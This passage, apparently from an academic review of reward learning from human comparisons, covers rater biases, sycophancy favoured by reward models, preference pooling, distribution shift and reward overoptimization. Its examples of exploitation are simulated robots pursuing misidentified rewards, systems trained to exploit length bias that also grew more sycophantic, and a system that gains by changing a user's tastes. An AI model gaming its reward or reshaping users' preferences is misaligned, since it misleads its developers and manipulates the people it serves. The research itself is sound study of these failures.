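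Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four small grid worlds, where a simulated person chose a path past patches of lava toward a goal. A robot knew the chosen path but assumed the wrong set of alternatives. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inference rather than on the one it would have made with the right alternatives. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake they tried. Some mistakes cancelled out on average. When the best path was in both the real and the assumed sets, the robot lost an average of 0.04 in reward by assuming too few alternatives and gained an average of 0.04 by assuming too many.

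One kind of mistake was much worse, with an average regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. It happened when the person couldn't take the best path and had some bad options that the robot didn't know about. Suppose all of her paths are long and cross lava, and she picks the least bad. If the robot assumes the alternatives were all shorter and crossed less lava, it infers that she wants long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues sampled most of these sets of options at random, so the averages don't show how often people cause such errors.

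This mistake is less likely with comparison data, because the rater sees both responses on the screen. But a rater who reads only the opening of a long response judges less text than the reward model receives. The risk is greater when a developer learns from whether users keep an answer, since a user may keep one only because they didn't know the system could have given a better one.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied biases in how people choose among the options they do have. They started from the Bellman equation, a standard rule for calculating a situation's value from the reward available now and the value of what is likely to follow. They then simulated biased people by changing one part of the rule at a time. For example, discounting the future more heavily produces a short-sighted person, and exaggerating the chance of good outcomes produces an optimist.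 They therefore knew each simulated person's biases and true rewards exactly.

Their most surprising result is that a bias can make a person easier to interpret if the system knows about the bias. In one driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap however much she valued speed, so watching her revealed almost nothing about her preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. With four possible reward functions, the initial uncertainty was log 4, or about 1.39. Watching the far-sighted driver reduced this by 0.004, while watching the short-sighted one reduced it by 0.70, about half. In randomly generated worlds, every bias tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses could improve inference in this way at some strength, given enough data.

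But when the system wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, inference could do worse than ignoring the person's behavior. In one of the grid worlds, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a large one. A system that assumes she considered both infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. Each time the system observes the same behavior, it becomes more confident in this false conclusion. In the random worlds, the wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves.

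Chan and colleagues also found that the system often didn't need an exact model of the bias. A model that included the person's short-sightedness without specifying its degree usually worked much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one test, even a model with the wrong mathematical form of short-sightedness did better.

This left open whether a nearly right model guarantees a nearly right reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in general there is no such guarantee. Their result applies when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any recorded set of actions and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model by less than that margin, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters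 is more than half the largest possible.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only at the exact actions the system recorded. Because the actions are continuous, these are isolated points, so the person's overall behavior barely differs from the model. But the system bases its inference entirely on those points. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to comparison data, because a rater comparing two responses doesn't have a continuous range of actions.

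Their second theorem is more encouraging. Write θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where KL measures how far people's actual behavior is from what the assumed model predicts for someone with the true reward θ*. The average is over the data sets that people might produce. As the rater model improves, the limit on the squared reward error therefore shrinks in proportion. Roughly, the condition rules out people who become less likely to choose something as its reward rises. Somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfy it.

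c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward. For a single Bradley–Terry gap, c is 0.25 when the gap is near zero but only about 0.0025 if the gap can reach 6 points, because a rater who almost always picks the same response reveals little about how much better it is. With gaps that large, the same flaw in the rater model allows a squared error about 100 times as large.

Hong and colleagues tested the bound with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model of the players from near-perfect play toward how they really played.

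The KL term can be large even when the reward model fits the comparisons well, because the term compares people's behavior with what the choice model predicts from the true reward, not the fitted one. Given the ideal scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy will pick the accurate, hedged answer over the wrong, confident one 88 percent of the time. She picks it 38 percent of the time, which makes the KL term about 0.71.

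If the rater noticed 95 percent of the difference in accuracy and gave confident answers a bonus of 0.1, she would pick the accurate answer 86 percent of the time. The KL term would be about 0.002, and the learned gap would be 1.8 instead of 2. So the theorem is reassuring if raters are only slightly biased, but we need studies of real raters to know whether they are.

### Biases in raters and in reward models

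Some of the best evidence comes from another part of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the study of crowdworkers and assertive responses. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, while a separate group rated the texts' overall quality. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

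This result could mean that the raters cared little about factual errors or that they didn't notice them. The study gives some reason to suspect they didn't notice. Crowdworkers had an agreement score of 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance, but only 0.64 on factual errors, which take work to check.

Raters also let one judgment affect another. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text written for a different request. Irrelevance to the request shouldn't affect whether a text's claims are true or whether it contradicts itself, but the crowdworkers rated these texts worse on both counts. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression and then look for faults that match it.

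The experts in this study were the researchers themselves. Their careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error showed that an assertive tone hides errors from crowdworkers. The checks also showed that texts in complex language contained fewer factual errors than the others, a difference that the crowdworkers' quick judgments didn't reflect. The researchers admit that they weren't strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis. They also cite Kabir and colleagues' study of programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

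These mistakes are systematic, so a reward model can learn them. Recent tests have found such patterns in reward models, though raters may not have caused all of them. Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models scored correct solutions to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. They then repeated the test with a wordier version of each correct solution, about 480 words long instead of 170. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct solution was of ordinary length but often picked that solution when it was longer, so it was apparently rewarding length rather than correctness.

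Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, tended to penalize length instead. Some scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Features other than length can also bias reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five biases related to style, including one based on the number of paragraphs.

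A bias toward agreeing with the user is more troublesome. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the reward model favored answers that agreed with it.

| Reward model | Favors agreement when the user is right | Favors agreement when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
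| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | nearly 100% | 58% |
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 60% | 63% |

A reward model that kept to its existing answers would score 100 percent in the middle column and zero in the last. The oldest model favored agreement about as often whether the user was right or wrong, while the AllenAI model almost always accepted a correct suggestion but also accepted most wrong ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a different test, comparing the average scores of 64 sampled responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. Agreement scored higher on a similar proportion of prompts across several benchmarks and reward model designs.

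Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared responses under the guidance of the constitution for another model, Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers fitted a reward model made of weighted, named criteria, so they could see how much each one mattered. Sycophancy got a positive weight, so Gemma's comparisons had apparently favored it despite the constitution.

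In an ordinary reward model, the same preference would have been spread across millions of parameters and much harder to find. But even a clear list of weights only describes the rater's choices, so the researchers had to consult the constitution to decide that the positive weight on sycophancy was a mistake.

### One function for many people

Most reward models are trained on comparisons from many people. Combining these comparisons can also cause errors, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

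Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the standard method as constructing a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices together. They assume that each real user values every response somewhere between 0 and 1 and compares responses by the Bradley–Terry model, using their own values multiplied by β. They then ask how good the resulting system is for the average user. Their measure is distortion:

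distortion = (best possible average value) / (average value that the method achieves).

Distortion measures how much value a method can lose in the worst case over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons. A method with a distortion of 1 always does as well as if it knew everyone's values. With a distortion of 3, users may get only a third of the value they could have had.

An example with β at 5 shows how the loss comes about. About 9 percent of users get a value of 1 from response a and nothing from any other response. The other 91 percent get nothing from a and 0.04 from each of the others. The first group picks a over any alternative 99 percent of the time. The second group only slightly prefers the alternatives, so it still picks a 45 percent of the time. Overall, a wins half of its comparisons.

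The other responses also tie with each other, so a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives every response the same score. Yet no user is indifferent between a and the alternatives, and a is worth about two and a half times as much to the average user as each alternative (about 0.092 versus 0.036). If there are many responses and each user gives only one comparison, no method can find a except by luck, because the data would look the same if any other response were the best one.

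The information is lost because the logistic function flattens out as preferences get stronger. The first group's preference is 25 times as strong as the second group's, but it moves the choice rate only about 10 times as far from 50 percent. A strong preference therefore has less influence on the pooled data than its strength justifies.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

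(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit without fitting scores. It treats training as a game in which two systems compete to produce the responses people prefer, and looks for a system that no rival beats on average. For standard RLHF with no constraint on drift from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and at least about β when β is large.

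| β | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any method can offer | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss gets worse as people choose more consistently, because a user who always picks the better response gives no sign of whether it is much better or only a little better.

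Developers normally limit drift, and RLHF can then do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Suppose β is 10 and almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Three users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the others at 0. Raters almost always compare a or b with c, and almost never compare a with b. Most users choose c over either one, so the few who value b can determine which of a and b scores higher. Response b beats c about 3.5 times in 10,000 and a beats c about 2.7 times, so b gets a higher score than a.

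This would do no harm if the system could produce c, but suppose the starting model almost never does and splits its responses evenly between a and b. The limit on drift lets the developer shift the system from one to the other, but not to c. RLHF shifts it to b, which is worth 0.0003 to the average user, although a is worth about 0.1, more than 300 times as much. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper bound, even for a fixed β.

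These are worst cases that depend on unusual populations, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that existing systems lose this much value. But their raters have no false beliefs and are never tired or distracted, so the loss comes entirely from fitting one function to people who want different things.

Distortion also requires a way to compare different people's utilities, which an ideal interpretation of each user may not supply. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's values on the same scale from 0 to 1 and average them, which assumes that one person's 1 can be compared with another's. But a person's choices don't determine the unit of her utilities, so an interpreter could know exactly what each of two people prefers without knowing how to weigh one person's preference against the other's.

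### Whether a better rater model would close the gap

Developers could respond by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with a more realistic one. In principle, this can work very well. Return to the rater who takes confidence for accuracy. Suppose the developer knows that she notices half of the difference in accuracy and gives confident answers a bonus of 1.5. Her choices show a gap of −0.5 between the accurate, hedged answer and the wrong, confident one. The developer can undo her bias by adding back the bonus and dividing by a half:

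(−0.5 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 2.

This equals the gap in the ideal interpretation. The correction doesn't have to be perfect to help. A developer who assumed a bonus of 1 would get a gap of 1, which is too small but has the right sign. Knowing what type of bias a person has helps a lot, as it did in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

It is hard to tell that she has this bias, because her comparisons fit equally well with full attention, no bias and a real half-point preference for the confident answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards is the general version of this problem. If the developer applied the same correction to a rater who really prefers the confident answer, the correction would replace his preference with somebody else's.

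A developer also cannot always learn the biases from more behavior of the same kind. Hong and colleagues describe how Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from their actions across several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for a related reason. If they had asked real subjects to report their rewards, they would have had to make assumptions about the biases in those reports, and they would not have detected a wrong assumption.

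An interpretationist should be less pessimistic than this suggests, because other behavior, such as how the Sydney raters respond when shown an atlas, can reveal a bias. A developer can also give raters questions with known answers and vary the tone of the responses. Such tests cost much more than ordinary comparisons, and they work best on questions whose answers somebody can check.

Researchers can also correct the reward model after training. Fein and colleagues found a direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates wordy solutions from short ones, and removed it. This greatly reduced the effect of length. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging and, in three of the models, the effect of answer order.

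Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. A user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, so a correction has to separate reasonable deference from flattery. Correcting for length raises a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer responses sometimes score higher because they contain more information, and that removing the whole effect would discard some of what people legitimately want.

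Biases can also be connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that length bias and sycophancy have nearly the same representation inside a reward model. When Beigi and colleagues trained a system to exploit one bias, it also exploited the other more. A developer who corrects biases one at a time may therefore push the system toward a remaining bias.

*From Constitutions to Control* suggests a more direct remedy, which is to decide beforehand that some criteria can count only for or only against a response. The comparisons could then determine how strongly the reward model penalizes sycophancy, but could never turn the penalty into a bonus. Like the principle of humanity, this rules out certain preferences before anyone looks at the choices, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to decide which preferences to rule out. Few people would object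 to ruling out a preference for sycophancy, but a similar rule against a confident tone would misrepresent the second Sydney rater.

None of these remedies helps with the distortion from pooling, because Gölz and colleagues already assume the rater model is right about every individual. The developer still lacks information about who wants what. If each user gave several comparisons, the developer might be able to work out which preferences go together. Gölz and colleagues prove their limit for every possible method only when each user gives one comparison, but it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when users give more.

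*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses what a developer may already know about users, such as their settings or custom instructions, to train one system that can respond differently to different groups, including overlapping ones. With enough data, every group gets a guarantee at least as strong as the one Nash learning gives the whole population. When almost all members of a group share a favorite response and the system is allowed to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

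They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. Training used a single simulated comparison per person, and other ratings from the same data measured how satisfied people would be. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires each user's group memberships during training and whenever it produces a response. If group membership carries no information about people's preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

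Raters grouped by preference can still make the same choices for different reasons. If both Sydney raters were in the same group, the system would learn from their comparisons to tell both of them that the capital is Sydney, but only one of them would want that answer.

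## Judging responses unlike those the raters compared

Distribution shift is hard to avoid, because users ask about new subjects and the next language model's answers differ from the ones the raters saw. A reward model that correctly scores responses like those in its comparison data may score other responses badly. Distribution shift also matters if the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, because r_∞ then depends on which pairs the raters compared. Two developers with the same raters and unlimited comparisons can then end up with different scores for the same responses.

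### High accuracy in training, failure elsewhere

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated robots. One reaches for a target, one feeds a patient with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a patient's arm. Each reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons of recorded attempts. The preferences came from a known reward function, so the researchers could check what the models had learned. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

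| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how such an accurate reward model can still fail. In almost every recorded attempt, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let y be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. Simplifying a little, the patient wants the spoon close to the mouth, so the correct score is −|y|, but the reward model learned −y. As long as the spoon stays in front of the face, the two scores rank every pair of attempts the same way. When the spoon is 20 centimeters behind the mouth, the correct score is −20 but the learned score is +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives when the spoon is at the mouth.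 The robot therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones. But in its training data, high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and none of the attempts in that data included spinning nearly as fast.

Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions. Adding noise to the preferences brought the learned function closer to the true one on situations in the comparison data, but moved it further away on situations the trained robots got into. A developer who measured the distance only on the comparison data would have picked the wrong reward model.

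These robots reached unfamiliar situations because training pushed them toward high scores, but a new system can also start in situations that the comparisons hardly cover. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a simulated running robot. The researchers trained an agent and a reward model together, using pairs of the agent's attempts for the comparisons. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch.

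McKinney and colleagues varied the original agent's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but the new agents ran worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled agent supplies mostly skilled attempts, so the reward model learns little about how to get from clumsy to competent running, which is what a beginner needs. The simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a wrong rater model can't explain the result. The researchers didn't find this pattern in a simple grid world, and they warn that the causes may differ in larger systems.

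In another grid world, an agent earned reward by staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agents spent most of their time in that room, so the data included little time in the other one, and the network sometimes gave high scores to parts of it. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging the scores of five networks reduced the stray high scores, so every new agent did at least as well as its original.

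This failure can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran the same kind of test on reward functions that its method had corrected, in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New agents did nearly as well as possible in all three, but in the glucose simulation their performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had while the reward was being learned.

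A wrong reward function may also do no harm for a while. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function that was fitted to true rewards instead of comparisons. It closely matched the true function in the game where it was trained but gave very different values in a second game. Agents trained on either function still earned almost the same reward in both games. But the learned function gave a high value to an object that destroys the goal, so in a game containing that object, an agent trained on this function would have headed for the object and earned nothing. The agents' good behavior in two games was therefore weak evidence that the learned function was right.

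### New data sets and newer models

For language models, the usual test is to train a reward model on one collection of comparisons and measure its accuracy on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with three collections about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones and compared them with large models trained on the collections' own labels. With the simplest training method, the models trained on the smaller models' labels were less accurate by an average of 1.01 percentage points on the collection they were trained on, and by 6.37 points on the others.

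The smaller models' labels accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.37 points. The other 5.2 or so came from the move between collections, since they would have remained with the original labels. Le and colleagues reduced the total to 5.45 points by penalizing a reward model for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. This fits the evidence that pretraining fills gaps in the comparisons, but most of the shortfall remained.

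It is harder to tell how much of the shortfall is error, because the collections differ in their prompts, their styles of response, the instructions raters followed, and the policies behind them. If one team of raters favors short answers and another favors thorough ones, a reward model can be right about the first team and still predict the second team's choices badly. To measure divergence from the ideal interpretation, a developer would need the same people to judge both the old and the new responses.

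Developers face a version of this problem each time they release a new model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations, retraining its reward models along the way. On batches of comparisons collected later, a reward model picked the preferred response only about 55 to 60 percent of the time when annotators judged existing conversations, and 50 to 55 percent when they chatted with the characters themselves, where guessing would score 50 percent. On a batch included in its training data, the figures were 74 and 67 percent.

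That drop probably overstates the effect of the shift, because a model has an advantage on a batch it trained on. As the characters improve, the two responses in a pair may also become closer in quality and harder to tell apart. Still, a reward model that barely beats guessing on the latest responses gives a developer little help in choosing between them. Meta accounts for this by collecting fresh comparisons for each generation and changing the chat model in small steps.

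A reward model's accuracy may fall more when the subject changes than when a different language model writes the responses. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a scoring model to separate AI agents' successful attempts at tasks from their failures, and measured the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure. On attempts by a language model it hadn't seen, that chance was 0.795 after training on one model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two models', not far below the roughly 0.86 it reached on familiar models. But on unfamiliar benchmarks it did no better than an untrained version of the same network, however large the training pool. The scoring model was trained to predict success rather than people's choices, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

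In at least one case, accuracy didn't fall. *SoliReward* (2025) presents a reward model for generated video that was 78.5 percent accurate at judging physical plausibility and deformities in videos like those in its training data, and 80.1 percent accurate on videos from elsewhere. The second set may have been easier. Accuracy on new data depends on how hard the new comparisons are as well as on what the reward model has learned, which makes all of these figures harder to interpret.

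### Scores that depend on which pairs the raters saw

In all these cases, more varied comparisons might fix the reward model. But when no set of scores fits the raters' choices, the scores it learns depend partly on how varied the comparisons are.

Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. Like the traveler's choices of resort, this pattern can't come from any set of scores. As Fang and colleagues explain, n items have n(n − 1)/2 separate choice probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free scores to represent them. That means two scores for three probabilities when there are three items, and 99 scores for 4,950 probabilities when there are 100. Using fewer numbers allows the model to predict choices between responses that nobody has compared, but it also makes those predictions risky.

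A developer who collects only A–B and B–C comparisons won't notice anything wrong. Each gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and both pairs fit perfectly. The model then adds the gaps and predicts that the rater will pick A over C with probability

σ(0.85 + 0.85) = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84.

She actually picks A over C 30 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval around the prediction would run from roughly 75 to 91 percent with 100 comparisons of each pair, and from about 84 to 85 percent with 10,000. The extra data would make the developer more confident in a prediction that is still more than 50 points too high.

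The table shows the limit scores for different mixes of comparisons from this rater, with the scores in each row shifted to average zero.

| Comparisons collected | A | B | C | Predicted chance of A over C (actual: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C only | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | 84% |
| B–C and C–A only | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 30% |
| C–A and A–B only | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 30% |
| All three pairs equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
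| 40% A–B, 40% C–A, 20% B–C | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 45% |

A developer using best-of-n sampling would serve A, B or C depending on which pair was missing from the data. Full coverage doesn't solve the problem. In the last row, the data include all three pairs in unlimited numbers, but C ranks first because A appears more often than the others.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that explains why. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the best-fitting scores give the correct average win rate for each response against that distribution, even if they give the wrong win rate for every individual pair. A response's score therefore depends on the responses it was compared with, as a chess rating depends on the opponents a player has faced. In the last row, C does well because it usually beats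 A, the most common opponent. The paper also proves that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't fit the choices, some change in how often the same responses appear will change the gaps between their scores.

Cycles can also arise when every rater is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses. One ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so across a population of consistent raters the three rates can't average more than two thirds. A cycle in which each preference holds 70 percent of the time therefore requires at least some raters to choose inconsistently themselves.

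Munos and colleagues avoid the dependence on the mix by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one a person would prefer, so the pairs don't have to fit a single list of scores. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, also estimate the probability for each pair first and then compute a ranking, for example from each item's average win rate against all the others. For the rater with the cycle, this gives a three-way tie however often each pair appeared, as long as every pair appeared. A developer with no comparisons of A and C would still have to guess which one the rater prefers.

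Average win rates don't reflect how large each win is. *AnyRank* (2026) gives the example of one system that scores 1 on 70 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest, and another that always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The first wins 70 percent of direct comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks it higher, even though its average score is 0.7 and the other's is 0.85.

When the rater's own choices are circular, an interpreter could describe the rule the rater follows. That rule predicts all three choices, so the interpreter wouldn't need to pick a row of the table. The reward model wrongly ranks the responses in an order that the rater doesn't have, and that order comes from which pairs the developer chose.

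### Preferences about unfamiliar responses

A reward model can be wrong about a novel response only if there is a fact about what the rater prefers, and often there plainly is. A real patient, in place of the simulated one, might never have seen or thought about a robot holding a spoon behind her head, but she would object at once because she wants to eat and the spoon there doesn't help. On Lewis's account, an interpretation has to fit what a person would do on evidence she never receives, so the ideal interpretation includes this preference even if no one has asked her about it. A reward model that prefers the spoon behind her head has therefore diverged from the ideal interpretation.

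Other dispositions form only when people meet the thing in question. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a rater would like a planned chatbot that remembers everything its users tell it. She would come to value its memory if it first reminded her of a friend's birthday, but hate it if it first brought up an old quarrel, and either reaction would last. Before she tries the chatbot, an interpreter can report how she would react to each introduction, but she has no unconditional preference for or against the chatbot. A reward model that scores its answers highly therefore isn't wrong about what she prefers now, though it could be wrong about what she will prefer after a particular introduction.

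A developer can get some evidence about which kind of case this is by introducing the same feature to similar people in different ways. If their judgments converge, they probably had a disposition that the trial revealed. If the judgments stay apart, the introduction helped to create them. (Convergence isn't proof, since every introduction might change people in the same direction.)

The system itself can change people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop the usual assumption that a person's reward function stays fixed, and let it change in response to what the system does. They argue that methods that assume a fixed reward function can end up rewarding a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want.

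In an invented example, a system sends a user a news digest every day for 100 days. At first she values a calm digest at 1 and an alarming one at 0. If she gets alarming digests for 30 days, she acquires a taste for them and from then on values an alarming digest at 3 and a calm one at 0. If she gets calm digests, her preferences don't change.

| Preferences used to add up the value | 100 calm digests | 100 alarming digests |
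|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 100 | 0 |
| Those she has on each day | 100 | 210 |
| Those she ends up with | 100 | 300 |

A system that maximizes her satisfaction, judged each day by her preferences that day, should send alarming digests. It can reach this result without ever being mistaken about her preferences. If the system planned fewer than 45 days ahead, changing her taste wouldn't increase her total satisfaction over that period. This agrees with Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that shorter planning horizons can partly reduce unwanted influence. Judging everything by her original preferences would also prevent the change, but it would penalize a system that taught her to enjoy something worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

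For a reward model, the error now has another part. Write r_I,0 for the ideal interpretation when the rater made her comparisons, and r_I,t for the ideal interpretation when the system is in use. Then

r̂ − r_I,t = (r̂ − r_I,0) + (r_I,0 − r_I,t).

The first difference is the error discussed so far. The second can be large even if the reward model was perfect when training ended. Fresh comparisons, like those Meta collects for each generation, help to keep it small, but they do so by tracking people's current preferences, including any changes the system itself has caused. In seven-day tests, the most successful versions of Meta's characters raised one measure of engagement by 8.8 percent and another by 19.4 percent. Engagement could have risen because the characters served existing preferences better or because users came to want more of the characters, and the totals don't distinguish the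 two.

An interpreter could distinguish them for a given user, since she knows how that user would have behaved without the characters. She could also report what the user thinks about the change. The reader of alarming digests might have been dismayed on the first day to learn what she would come to enjoy, and glad of the change on the hundredth. The ideal interpretation of her can include both attitudes, each at a different time, but knowing them doesn't tell a developer which one the system should serve.

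## What happens when a system is optimized against the learned reward

New subjects and new language models expose a reward model to unfamiliar responses more or less by accident. Optimization also produces unfamiliar responses, but it favors the ones with the highest learned reward. A reward model's highest scores tend to be too high, even if it is right on average.

### Why the highest scores are overestimates

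Write the learned reward of a response as its value under the ideal interpretation plus an error:

r̂ = r_I + e.

A response can get a high r̂ because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Picking the response with the highest r̂ therefore favors large positive errors as well as good responses.

Suppose that r_I and e vary independently across a system's responses to a prompt, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the reward model doesn't overrate responses on average. Draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward. Its score is about 3.55 on average, of which half, about 1.77, is value and the other half is error. Choosing the response with the highest r_I instead would give a value of about 2.51 on average.

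Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case:

average r_I among responses scoring r̂ = r̂ × Var(r_I) / (Var(r_I) + Var(e)).

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the value, then on average 80 percent of a high score reflects value. The rule predicts that value still rises with the score, but by less than the score does. A developer who knew both variances could correct the overestimate by shrinking every score, which wouldn't change which option scored highest.

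Optimization makes things worse only if the errors grow faster than the value as the scores rise. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the comparison data, so a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any the raters compared, and at that point extra length doesn't improve them. The feeding robot failed in the same way when it moved the spoon past the patient's mouth.

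### The overoptimization curves

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the KL divergence between the optimized system and the system it started from. If the starting system gives response y with probability Q(y) and the optimized system gives it with probability P(y), then

KL = sum over all y of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence, measured in nats when natural logarithms are used, grows as the optimized system concentrates on responses that used to be rare. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In the earlier example, where best-of-64 raised the share of the wrong, confident answer from 5 to 96 percent, the KL divergence was about 2.7 nats.

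By 2022, researchers had often seen systems get worse under too much optimization, but collecting enough human judgments to measure the effect was too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized a language model against each one. Because the gold model could score any response without human labels, they could track the gold score throughout optimization.

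The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, and the starting system's gold score set to zero, these curves fit well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

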